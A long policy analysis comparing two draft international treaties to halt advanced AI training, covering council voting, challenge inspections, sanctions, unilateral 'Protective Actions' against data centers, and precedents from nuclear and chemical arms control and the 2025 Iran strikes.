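A simple calculation supports them on speed. Suppose each member has a 90% chance of approving a proposal, independently of the others. A council that needs unanimity would then approve it 81% of the time with two members, 59% with five and 21% with fifteen. Real governments influence each other, so the true figures would differ, but every new member with a veto could also refuse. The November draft lets the council admit countries with significant power or leverage over AI. MIRI, however, describes a council "initially and perhaps ultimately consisting of the U.S. and China."

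The November draft also relies much more on the two countries' own intelligence services. The technical staff would have to give them everything it learned, including what other countries had declared. The agency in the September version would keep declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the arrangement to a wartime alliance between rivals. The Western Allies fought alongside the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. Great powers in such alliances don't usually take orders from a majority of smaller allies, so the comparison fits a two-member council better than one of fifteen. But MIRI accepts that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. China's civil war resumed in earnest within a year of Japan's defeat, while a halt to AI development might have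 to last decades.

### Who decides what

The drafts divide the main decisions as follows:

| Decision | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an emergency change to the limits after 30 days | Majority of the council members voting | United States and China together |
| Allow an exception to the training limits | 10 of 15 council members | Technical staff, unless either country vetoes it |
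| Order a challenge inspection | 8 of 15 council members | United States and China together |
| Appoint or recall the Director-General | 10 of 15 council members | United States and China together |
| Adopt the budget | Conference of all parties | United States and China together |
| Amend the treaty | All parties, with none opposed | United States and China together |

Exceptions are the only item in the table that the November draft leaves to the technical staff. An exception would stand unless the United States or China objected, even if it allowed a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the September draft, the council would have to vote for each exception.

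Under both drafts, the Director-General's 30-day emergency changes could cover the permitted cluster size and the boundaries of restricted research as well as the training limits. To extend a change under the September draft, the council would seek consensus for up to 24 hours and then vote. If only ten members attended, six votes could set a worldwide limit, even with the United States and China absent. Under the November draft, either country could let the change lapse. Their general veto over the technical staff might also allow them to cancel it sooner, though the draft does not make this clear.

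Scher and colleagues think the need for consensus would protect the agreement from short-term pressure to relax the limits. Consensus would make the limits harder to raise, but a fixed limit gets weaker every year as training methods improve, so a deadlock would relax the treaty without a vote. One solution would be to make limits easier to lower than to raise. For example, an emergency reduction could stay in force until both countries agreed to lift it. But one country could then prolong a mistaken restriction indefinitely.

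Amendments have the opposite problem in the September draft, because any party could block one. A third of the parties would have to support even considering an amendment. If the council then recommended it, it would pass unless a party rejected it within 90 days. Treaties with many members are hard to change. Governments have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved expanding its board from 35 seats to 43, but by 2025 too few had ratified the change for it to take effect.

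The November council could amend the agreement by itself. It would have to send proposals to the other parties with an explanation, and they could suggest their own amendments, but they would have no vote, even on changes to the council. The drafters' notes say that major revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but the agreement's text does not require this. A country that disliked an amendment could withdraw, but would have to give up its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

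### How other treaties authorize inspections

Under both drafts, any party could request a challenge inspection. If the council approved, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials from other parties could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. A majority of the council could raise this cap under the September draft, but the United States or China could block an increase under the November draft.

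*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical treaties the strongest precedents for AI rules that need binding commitments and inspections. The two treaties have very different rules for inspecting a suspected site.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, has a council of 41 elected members. No country has a permanent seat, and Russia lost its seat in a 2023 election. The convention makes a challenge inspection hard to stop. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. The council may stop it only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused cannot vote.

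Scher and colleagues based their challenge inspections on this convention but reversed the voting rule, so that an inspection needs the council's approval. They don't mention this difference in their notes on the article. They also made access faster than under the convention, which gives a country up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them inside the site.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule has hardly been tested, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared exposing their intelligence sources or provoking a request in return. If such fears keep members from requesting inspections, an easy voting rule is of little use.

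The IAEA's 35-member board also has no veto and decides most questions by simple majority. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, although Russia and China voted against. Either country could have vetoed a similar resolution in the Security Council, on which the IAEA depends for enforcement, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out.

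The IAEA can also ask for a special inspection when it doesn't have enough information to do its job, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). But no voting rule can force a government to admit inspectors. In 1993 the IAEA wanted to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, partly because of intelligence from member states. The board backed the request, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a decision it later suspended.

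The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, like the chip drafts, would require approval for an inspection. The Federation of American Scientists describes a council of 51 members elected from six regions, at least 30 of whom would have to vote in favor. The treaty has not taken effect, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

Treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly avoided votes. New START, which took effect in 2011, gave each side the right to up to 18 inspections a year, but only at sites the other had declared. Under START I, a country could ask to visit an undeclared site, but the host could offer a different way of settling the concern. Neither treaty gave automatic access to undeclared sites, which is some evidence that the November draft is realistic about what great powers will accept.

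The atomic planners of 1946 wanted to go further. That December, the UN Atomic Energy Commission said in its first report that no government should be able to use a veto to obstruct inspection. Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, said much the same that month, though he wanted to keep the veto in the Security Council.

But the planners left most of the Atomic Development Authority's governance undecided. Neither the Acheson-Lilienthal report nor Baruch's speech specified which countries would sit on its board or how many votes a decision would need. Baruch asked for competent staff, recruited internationally as far as possible. When its talks stalled in 1948, the Commission had ruled out a veto like the one in the November draft but had still not agreed on a board.

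### A secret site in the United States

Suppose a defector and satellite images point to an undeclared data center in the United States with 20,000 H100s, and China requests an inspection.

Under the September draft, China would need eight votes for the inspection. The United States could vote against it, but to block it would have to persuade seven other members to oppose it or abstain. If Britain and France sided with the United States and Russia sided with China, China would need the votes of six of the ten elected members.

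Under the November draft, the United States could stop the inspection by voting no, and so could China if the site were in China. Together, the two countries could order an inspection anywhere else, but neither could force one on the other.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, China would not need anyone's approval for the inspection. If China and the United States were both on the council, only the other 39 members could vote, and the United States would need 31 of them to stop the inspection. It would go ahead if nine members declined to vote against it.

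In the equivalent nuclear case, the IAEA's board could not order the United States or China to open a secret site, because both are recognized nuclear powers and choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection.

| Rule | Votes needed | Who could stop the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| September draft | 8 of 15 in favor | Any 8 members that withheld support |
| November draft | 2 of 2 in favor | The United States or China alone |
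| Chemical Weapons Convention | None in favor | 31 of 41 members, without the accuser and the accused |
| Test-ban treaty | 30 of 51 in favor | Any 22 members that withheld support |
| IAEA, for a recognized nuclear power | No vote would be enough | The accused |

A majority vote would make a country's refusal to admit inspectors easier to interpret, though it could not force American soldiers to let them in. Under the September draft, a country that kept its site closed after losing the vote would be breaking the treaty. The November draft would let it vote no and keep the site closed without breaking the treaty, so other governments would not know whether it was hiding a training run or protecting military secrets unrelated to AI.

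This uncertainty could be dangerous because neither draft requires a vote before a country takes Protective Action. China could move from a blocked inspection to sabotage or an attack, when an inspection might have shown that the suspicion was wrong. By letting the accused block the inspection, the November draft removes one of the best chances to settle the matter peacefully.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) concludes from the nuclear treaties that AI rules should prevent powerful countries from shielding themselves. The drafters could do this by adopting the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, which would require 12 votes on the September council to stop an inspection. If the accuser and the accused were both members, only the 13 others could vote, so any two of them could keep the council from stopping the inspection.

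The chemical rule would have an even stronger effect on the November council. One member could never reach three quarters of the votes alone, so every request against the United States or China would go ahead. The two countries would in effect have a mutual right of inspection like the one in New START, extended to secret sites. Both would worry about spying, though the yearly cap would limit the number of visits. The treaty would have to reserve some of the 20 inspections for each rival, or a government friendly to the inspected country could use them up on harmless sites.

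The accused country would still have one way to delay an inspection, because both drafts require the host country to approve the inspectors. The technical staff would keep lists of approved inspectors, but a government could be slow to approve anyone. The Chemical Weapons Convention closes this loophole by forbidding a country to reject inspectors already on its list once it is notified of an inspection.

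The veto matters more than the 24 hours of notice. A site with 20,000 H100s would need about 292 days for a run as large as the biggest of 2025, and a veto could keep inspectors out for that whole time. During the notice period, the site could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take about 14 hours. The operators could also delete a model and its records, but they would struggle to get 20,000 chips past the officials outside, and the undeclared cluster would itself be a violation.

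### Countries without a vote

The September draft would give most countries at least a small say, which may make them more willing to accept intrusive inspections. Belfield notes that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the IAEA. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but governments now widely respect much more intrusive inspections. The chip treaty would require strict inspections within months, while the IAEA had decades to build acceptance of its own.

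Other countries could influence the November coalition by requesting inspections, attending a review conference every three years and sending a representative to the division that classifies restricted research. The council could invite some of them to join its discussions and see sensitive information, but they could not vote.

They would not have to pay for the institution either, because only council members would contribute to its regular budget. In the September draft, all parties would contribute on a scale derived from the UN's, under which the United States pays 22% and China about 20%. If the agency used those shares unchanged, the two countries would provide more than two fifths of its money but have only two of the council's 15 votes. American and Chinese legislators might object to that, and other governments might object to an institution that the two powers financed and ran.

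The November draft would let the United States and China order an inspection in India or Brazil, which could not order one in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also has two classes of members, and nearly every country joined it. The November draft is fairer than that treaty in one important way, because the United States and China would have to obey the same training limits as everyone else. But unlike the treaty's five nuclear powers, they could rewrite the agreement without asking the other members.

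Some countries have enough leverage to demand more. If the Netherlands or South Korea refused to join, the coalition would lose control of equipment or memory chips that it needs to track. The council could offer them seats, but each new member would also get a veto over all its decisions. The September draft suggests avoiding this by using different procedures for different decisions, depending on their impact and urgency.

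The best compromise would probably combine parts of each model. The United States and China could keep joint control over raising the limits, since no increase or cut will last if either rejects it, but emergency cuts could take effect at once. Challenge inspections could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, so that neither country could block an inspection of itself. Amendments could require the consent of both powers and perhaps two thirds of the other parties. This system would be more complicated than either draft, and the two powers might reject the inspection rule, but it would limit their vetoes to the decisions that most need their consent.

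The two powers could also agree first and then bring the result into a UN body. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a 2025 proposal by Robinson for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency under UN auspices. Washington and Beijing would begin negotiating immediately and aim to set up an initial agency by 2028. Other countries would then join an institution whose main terms the two powers had already settled, so its legitimacy would depend on how much those countries could still change.

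### Taiwan's position

Taiwan would have no seat under either draft. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections without joining, as it does for nuclear energy.

Taiwan's nuclear arrangement shows that inspections can work without representation. Taiwan lost its place in the IAEA in 1971, when the agency recognized the government in Beijing, but inspections continued. The arrangement has depended heavily on American influence. In the 1970s and again in 1988, Washington pressed Taiwan to end secret nuclear weapons research.

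A chip treaty would affect Taiwan's economy much more, and China would help run the treaty. Under the September draft, eight council members could order an inspection of a Taiwanese chip factory over American objections. A majority could also tighten the definitions that determine which chips and equipment the treaty covers. Under the November draft, the United States could block both actions. Taiwan might therefore be safer with the November draft's two-member council, as long as Washington was willing to use its veto on Taiwan's behalf. The veto would not protect Taiwan if the United States and China agreed to limit its chip production as part of a larger bargain.

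The drafts also leave unclear who would represent Taiwan during an inspection. The host must approve the inspectors, and Beijing could claim that right. A separate agreement could give that right to the authorities who actually control the factories, without calling Taiwan a state. China would have to accept that wording before inspectors could rely on access to the world's most important chip plants.

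## Punishing violations without a great-power veto

If a chip treaty's council finds that a country has broken the rules, other governments still have to punish it or disable its chips. The violator may be a great power with a vote on its own case. The same problem divided the UN Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had left punishment out, but Baruch put it at the center of the American plan.

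### Baruch's demand for certain punishment

In his speech of June 14, Baruch told the Commission that countries had tried simply renouncing weapons before, without success, and that people now wanted "an international law with teeth in it." He asked for penalties as immediate and certain as possible for five offenses:

- illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb;
- illegally possessing or separating bomb material;
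- seizing a plant or other property that the Atomic Development Authority owned or had licensed;
- willfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- running a dangerous project without a license or in breach of one.

He also suggested that the United Nations could punish individuals, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest, in a footnote to the November draft, that governments might extend the concept of crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately tries to build ASI at everyone else's expense. The International Criminal Court, which tries such crimes, would have little reach over the leading AI companies, because neither the United States nor China has joined it.

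Baruch saw the veto as the main obstacle to punishing violations. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can order sanctions or military action only if none of its five permanent members objects. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. He argued that a country might need 12 months to build a bomb after seizing a plant, which left too little time for a long debate. American officials also thought the Soviet Union or one of its allies was the most likely violator, and Moscow had used its veto often in the first months of the United Nations.

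The proposal reversed American policy. A year earlier, the United States had insisted on the veto, partly because it would not let other countries order its forces into action. Baruch limited the exception to atomic energy, and President Truman approved it before the speech.

Gromyko rejected the exception five days later. He said attempts to undermine unanimity among the great powers were incompatible with the interests of the United Nations, and in July he called abandoning unanimity "wrong, and perhaps fatal". The Soviet government had a practical reason to object, because the United States and its friends could nearly always outvote it. The American delegation replied that countries would accept the exception freely by joining the treaty, and that the veto would remain for everything else.

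### Acheson's objection

Acheson's committee and the consultants who had written the original report all opposed Baruch's sanctions, apparently because they thought them unworkable. They regarded the Atomic Development Authority mainly as a warning system. While they were drafting the report, one of them imagined the ruler of a country called Ruritania sending soldiers to seize an atomic plant. He would need about a year to make a bomb, and during that time the other members would go to war with him using conventional weapons, with the plant as their first target. Pause advocates later proposed treating a rogue data center the same way.

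Foreign diplomats also had doubts. They applauded Baruch's speech in public, but according to TIME's *International Faces to the Sun*, delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

Acheson explained his own view on November 2, 1946, to John Ross, an adviser to the American delegation. According to Ross's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Acheson said that no marshal or sheriff could automatically enforce a treaty against a great power. The only violator Americans worried about, he said, was the Soviet Union. If it broke the treaty, countries would divide into two blocs of roughly equal strength and there would be war, regardless of the treaty. He contrasted this with opium control, where the violators are individuals whom governments can punish. Governments could hardly be expected to police themselves. He still wanted an enforcement system, but warned against relying on it heavily.

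Acheson was right that changing a voting rule does not supply an army. But his argument assumes that the same two blocs would form regardless of who was at fault. A formal finding against the violator might persuade some countries to abandon it, or at least to stop trading with it. Losing trade could matter more for AI chips than for atomic bombs, because building a large data center requires equipment from several countries.

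Baruch's staff looked to Article 51 of the UN Charter for a way around the veto. The article recognizes a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". A country does not need the Security Council's permission to defend itself, so no other country can veto its decision. In July 1946 the American delegation had suggested that the atomic treaty could define "armed attack" to include some of the steps leading up to one. Ross recorded that by November, Baruch's staff wanted to interpret Article 51 as creating an obligation as well as a right. Acheson didn't think this would help much.

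The Atomic Energy Commission's proposals included both Baruch's rule and the self-defense argument. According to a press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the proposed treaty would have barred any veto protecting a willful violator, and a grave violation might also have given other countries the right to defend themselves. The November draft revives the self-defense argument but not the veto ban.

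### Sanctions and vetoes under later treaties

Later treaties left punishment to the Security Council, where the veto remained. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no penalties. If the IAEA's board finds a country in breach of its safeguards agreement, it reports the country to the Security Council. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can also take serious cases to the United Nations.

Within a week of North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which banned trading major weapons and nuclear-related goods with North Korea and selling it luxury goods. Scher and colleagues cite the resolution as a precedent for punishing a country that has already left a treaty, though North Korea tested five more bombs by 2017.

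In Syria's case, the veto blocked collective punishment but did not prevent a country from acting alone. International investigators found that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed Security Council sanctions. That April, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Three days later, without the Council's approval, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base from which it said the attack had come.

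Diplomats designed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran so that a veto could restore sanctions but not block them. If a participant complained of a serious violation, the UN sanctions that the Security Council had lifted would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, but Russia and China refused to recognize them.

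A chip treaty could borrow this procedure. Sanctions listed in advance would begin automatically after a complaint unless both the United States and China voted to stop them. This would prevent either country from shielding itself, but it would also make a false complaint damaging, and governments might still ignore the sanctions, as Russia and China did.

### From complaint to finding under Article XI

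The November draft instead relies on a procedure for resolving disputes, followed by a council vote. Article XI sets out the steps:

1. A party with a concern notifies the country involved, the Director-General and the Executive Council. The concern may be about a possible violation, an ambiguous situation or the misuse of a Protective Action.
2. The accused country acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and provides an explanation within five days.
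3. If the explanation is not good enough, the accuser can ask the council for help, including a challenge inspection. The council shares relevant information and can ask the technical staff to collect documents, hold closed meetings and recommend a solution.
4. If the council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring or restrictions, require the country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions.

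The procedure also covers offenses against whistleblowers, such as dismissing them or revealing their names.

These rules are modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a country up to ten days to answer a complaint. In notes on the September draft, If Anyone Builds It explains that the drafters cut this to five days because digital technology moves quickly, and that even five may be too long.

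The procedure is probably too slow for the largest sites. Even if the council decides immediately, it takes six days, with five for an explanation and one for access to the site. In that time, at the efficiency MIRI assumes, a site with 100,000 H100s could do about 50 times as much computation as the 10²⁴ FLOP limit allows, or a tenth of a training run as large as the biggest of 2025. The largest existing data center could complete a run of that size by the time the explanation was due. Scher and colleagues hope the procedure is fast enough that countries will wait for a ruling before they act, but they accept that no agreement can force countries to wait.

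The council's power to punish is also limited. It can only call for sanctions, so they would work only if governments chose to impose them. Scher and colleagues note that the council could take its recommendations to the United Nations, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's council can. The United States and China would again have vetoes in the Security Council.

The main gap is in the Executive Council, which decides by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each block a finding against itself or a friendly country. The draft does not require the accused to abstain, and such a rule would not work well in a council of two because it would leave the accuser as the only judge.

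The drafters could instead give the decision to an outside court. The Chemical Weapons Convention encourages its members to take disputes to the International Court of Justice where appropriate. A court could rule on who had broken the treaty but could not enforce its ruling. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua, and the United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

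### Acting alone under Article XII

A party that fails to get a finding can still take a Protective Action alone. Article XII requires "credible evidence" that a government or anyone else is conducting, or is about to conduct, activities aimed at developing or deploying ASI in violation of the agreement. Article XII applies to countries that never joined, and Article XV clarifies that it also applies to those that have withdrawn, even if they have given up their chips as required.

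This could cover many cases that are not very dangerous. The parties would presume that any unauthorized training above the limits was aimed at ASI, so a secret run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP could meet the definition even if it produced a model weaker than many existing ones. The main protection against overreaction is the requirement that a Protective Action be necessary and proportionate.

Governments would normally have to try other measures first, such as restricting trade, imposing economic sanctions, freezing assets, denying visas or appealing to the Security Council. They could skip these steps in an emergency or when time was short. Since a large data center can complete a dangerous amount of training within weeks or days, a government could plausibly claim that time was short in almost any serious case.

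The Protective Actions in Article XII range from cyberattacks on AI development to seizing chip clusters and destroying them by military force. The government taking the action would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending it, immediately or as soon as security allowed. It could not use the action to annex territory, change a government, extract resources or pursue wider military aims. It should limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

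The other parties would promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or an act of aggression, or respond to it with reprisals or sanctions. The Executive Council would review every action afterwards. If it found the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it could impose the same penalties as for any other violation.

But the review would need consensus too. If the United States destroyed a data center in China that turned out to be harmless, the United States could block a finding that it had acted wrongly. China could do the same after an attack on an American site. Any finding against the target or the attacker would need the consent of both countries, so only they could protect themselves. The table shows which of them could block a finding in each case.

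| Protective Action | Could the target block a finding that it broke the agreement? | Could the attacker block a finding that its action was unjustified? |
|---|---|---|
| The United States strikes a site in China | Yes | Yes |
| China strikes a site in Brazil | No | Yes |
| India strikes a site in Pakistan | No | No |
| Brazil sabotages a site in the United States | Yes | No |

Brazil would be in the weakest position. In theory, it could take a Protective Action against an American site, but it lacks the military power to do so safely, and the two council members could punish it afterwards.

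The promise not to retaliate would also be fragile. It covers only actions that meet Article XII's requirements, and the country under attack would probably deny that the attack met them. If the attacker could block the council's finding, nobody would have the authority to settle the dispute, and the attacked country would have to accept the loss or retaliate.

Cyprus shows how an intervention under a right to act alone can outlast its purpose. Under a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey could each act to restore the island's constitutional order if joint action proved impossible. After a Greek-backed coup in 1974, Turkey invoked the treaty and invaded, and its troops have stayed in the north since. Article XII's ban on permanent occupation improves on that treaty, but it would depend on the same two-member council.

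Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent. It also lets them write limits on the use of force into the agreement, whereas most treaties don't mention the subject. As precedents they cite sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack that wrecked many of its centrifuges, the 2025 airstrikes on its nuclear sites, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. All these targets were in countries without nuclear weapons, so the precedents don't show how to enforce the agreement against the United States or China.

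### Yudkowsky's airstrike

Yudkowsky had made the threat of force explicit in TIME in March 2023. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* proposed a moratorium with no exceptions, even for militaries, and immediate international agreements to keep the prohibited work from moving abroad. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreements was building a GPU cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war between countries less than a violation of the moratorium.

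In its next, even more controversial passage, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* said that governments should put preventing extinction by AI ahead of preventing a full nuclear exchange. It also said that nuclear-armed countries should be willing to run "some risk" of such an exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger from AI more than the likelihood that his proposals would start a nuclear war. In an online discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader defended the proposal as an international treaty "with teeth". Another replied that it went much further, because it would allow attacks on countries that had never signed.

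Yudkowsky later said that he had not called for a nuclear first strike. He meant that governments should be prepared to attack a data center with conventional weapons, even if the country that owned it had nuclear weapons and might retaliate. Such an attack could still lead to nuclear war, since that country would decide how to respond.

In another discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a commenter thought the disagreement was really about how likely catastrophe was. They expected nearly everyone to find the proposals deranged if the chance was about 1% and to support them if it was above 50%.

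The relevant probability for an airstrike, however, is more specific. Suppose that ASI would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that bombing a particular data center would have a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed a quarter of humanity. These figures are only illustrations. The expected loss from the strike would be:

2% × 25% = 0.5% of humanity

The expected loss from leaving the site alone would be 10% times the chance that the site would produce ASI. The two losses are equal when that chance is 5%. Even a government very worried about ASI should therefore refuse to bomb a site unlikely to produce it. Yudkowsky would put the danger from ASI much higher than 10%, and he might add that extinction would prevent all future lives. Both changes would lower the threshold, but the government would still need good evidence about the site. The calculation also assumes that the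 strike would work.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes the line about airstrikes but argues that such enforcement would probably be unnecessary. It treats the race to ASI as a trust dilemma, in which every country would rather hold back as long as it believes the others are doing so. Once leaders understood how dangerous the race was for everyone, fear of a conflict might be enough to keep them in the agreement. This depends on leaders agreeing about the danger. Scher and colleagues want to keep military action as a last resort because some leaders might wrongly expect to benefit from a recklessly built ASI.

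### Whether self-defense covers a data center

Article XII bases Protective Actions partly on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. It adds that the scale and speed of the threat from ASI may require pre-emptive action. The treaty needs this argument because the Charter otherwise forbids countries to use force against each other without the Security Council's approval. Article 103 gives the Charter priority over any other treaty, so countries can't create a new right to attack outsiders by signing an agreement among themselves.

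International lawyers have long disagreed about whether self-defense can begin before an attack. Derek Bowett argued in *Self-Defence in International Law* (1958) that Article 51 preserved an older customary right to act first against an imminent attack, because the Charter calls self-defense an "inherent" right. Ian Brownlie disagreed in *International Law and the Use of Force by States* (1963), because Article 51 allows self-defense only if an armed attack "occurs".

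The older right of self-defense was narrow. In 1837, British forces destroyed the American steamer *Caroline*, which was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many lawyers now accept a strike against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept one against a danger that might appear in several years. In 2004, a panel of senior statesmen appointed by the UN secretary-general said that a country facing a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council.

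Some lawyers define an imminent attack more flexibly. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that governments also consider whether they would have another chance to act effectively. He was writing about attacks by terrorists and other groups, but pause advocates could use the same argument, because once a dangerous model has been widely copied, destroying the data center where it was trained may achieve nothing.

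Even this broader definition requires an expected armed attack. A company training an ASI might intend only to sell a product, and its government might believe the product was safe. Any attack would come later, from an AI that neither controlled, and nobody could be sure that the training run would produce such an AI. To cover this case, lawyers would have to extend self-defense from planned attacks to extremely dangerous accidents.

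Governments have sometimes bombed dangerous objects that had no hostile owner. In 1967, after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British waters, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, discusses the case as an example of necessity, a separate excuse for acting against a grave and imminent peril. But its rules do not let necessity excuse aggression against another country, and a data center on foreign soil is very different from an abandoned ship at sea.

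Milder measures, and measures against countries that have joined, are easier to justify legally. Members could agree to let others inspect or disable equipment on their territory, though it is unclear how far that consent would bind a government that later withdrew it. If a member broke the agreement, others could lawfully respond with sanctions and other measures short of force. Cyberattacks would be harder to classify because their effects could range from deleted files to a fire.

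The safest legal basis for military action would be a Security Council resolution. The Council can authorize force against a threat to peace even when nobody has attacked, so it could declare unauthorized ASI development to be such a threat when the treaty took effect. But its permanent members would be unlikely to authorize attacks on themselves.

### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Nine days later the United States bombed three sites, including the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. Scher and colleagues cite both attacks as precedents for Protective Actions.

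Israel justified its attacks as self-defense, and the United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defense with Israel, to destroy Iran's enrichment capacity and keep it from getting a nuclear weapon. But the IAEA's director-general, Rafael Grossi, said that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build one. American and Iranian negotiators had planned to meet again two days after the first Israeli attack, so it was hard to argue that diplomatic options were exhausted.

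Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, argued that Israel's attack was illegal even under the broadest plausible reading of anticipatory self-defense, unless there was convincing evidence that Iran had already decided to use a bomb once it had one. The Israeli law professors Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany thought the attack might instead be a new stage in an existing armed conflict. Iran and Israel had exchanged direct missile attacks in 2024, and Iran had long supported groups fighting Israel. If they are right, the case offers little support for bombing a data center in a country with which the attacker is at peace.

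China's reaction makes the strikes an awkward precedent for an agreement led by Washington and Beijing. The Chinese foreign ministry condemned the American attack as a serious violation of the UN Charter. Under Article XII, China would agree in advance to accept similar attacks.

Governments had been more united in 1981, when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. The Security Council, with American support, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the bombing led Iraq to start a more determined and more secret effort to build a nuclear weapon.

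The 2025 strikes badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but as a result the IAEA lost much of its knowledge of the program. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July, and inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which is more than ten significant quantities by the IAEA's measure. A country whose data center had been bombed might likewise expel the treaty's inspectors. It would still have its researchers, its code and any chips it had kept elsewhere, and other governments would have lost their best way to find out what it did with them.

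## Relying on threatened sabotage instead of a treaty

Some strategists think the threat of attack could restrain AI development without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, governments would not try to dominate the world through AI because they would expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

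### Why a government would sabotage a rival's project

If a country built ASI and kept control of it, that country might develop weapons that nobody could match, and perhaps find a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces. If it lost control, the ASI could threaten everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a great power would rather disable a rival's ASI project than wait for either outcome.

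The threat depends on how far ahead the rival is. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, point out that in 2025 China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal American models. They doubt that such a small lead would let one country dominate the other.

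Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a small lead could grow quickly. They expect an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research without human help. If research then went ten times as fast, a country with a three-month lead could make 30 months' worth of ordinary progress before its rival started.

Under MAIM, a government would respond in steps, which gives its rival several chances to back down. It would begin by spying on the rival's project, and could then move on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and military strikes on data centers. The last step would be attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

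Hendrycks and colleagues believe that something like this is already the default, because AI companies have poor security and their data centers are exposed. They deny that they are calling for attacks, and they propose several measures to make the situation more stable:

- Governments would tell each other which AI projects they could not accept and how they would respond.
- Companies would build large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
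- Governments would avoid hardening data centers against attack, since a rival could see this as preparation for a bid for dominance.
- Inspections, perhaps with the help of AI, would show which sites only served ordinary customers.
- Rivals might eventually share off-switches for dangerous projects.

They reject a moratorium by treaty because they expect governments to break any promise that isn't backed by verification or force. This is a reasonable objection to a voluntary pause, but it applies less to the November draft, which provides for both.

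### Prevention instead of retaliation

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after a surprise attack. In both cases, fear of the response is supposed to prevent the first move. But under MAD a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack before its rival has used its AI, or even finished building it.

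Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal way to enforce the rules. A government with nuclear missiles on submarines can wait until it is sure that it is under attack, but under MAIM a government that waits for certainty may be too late.

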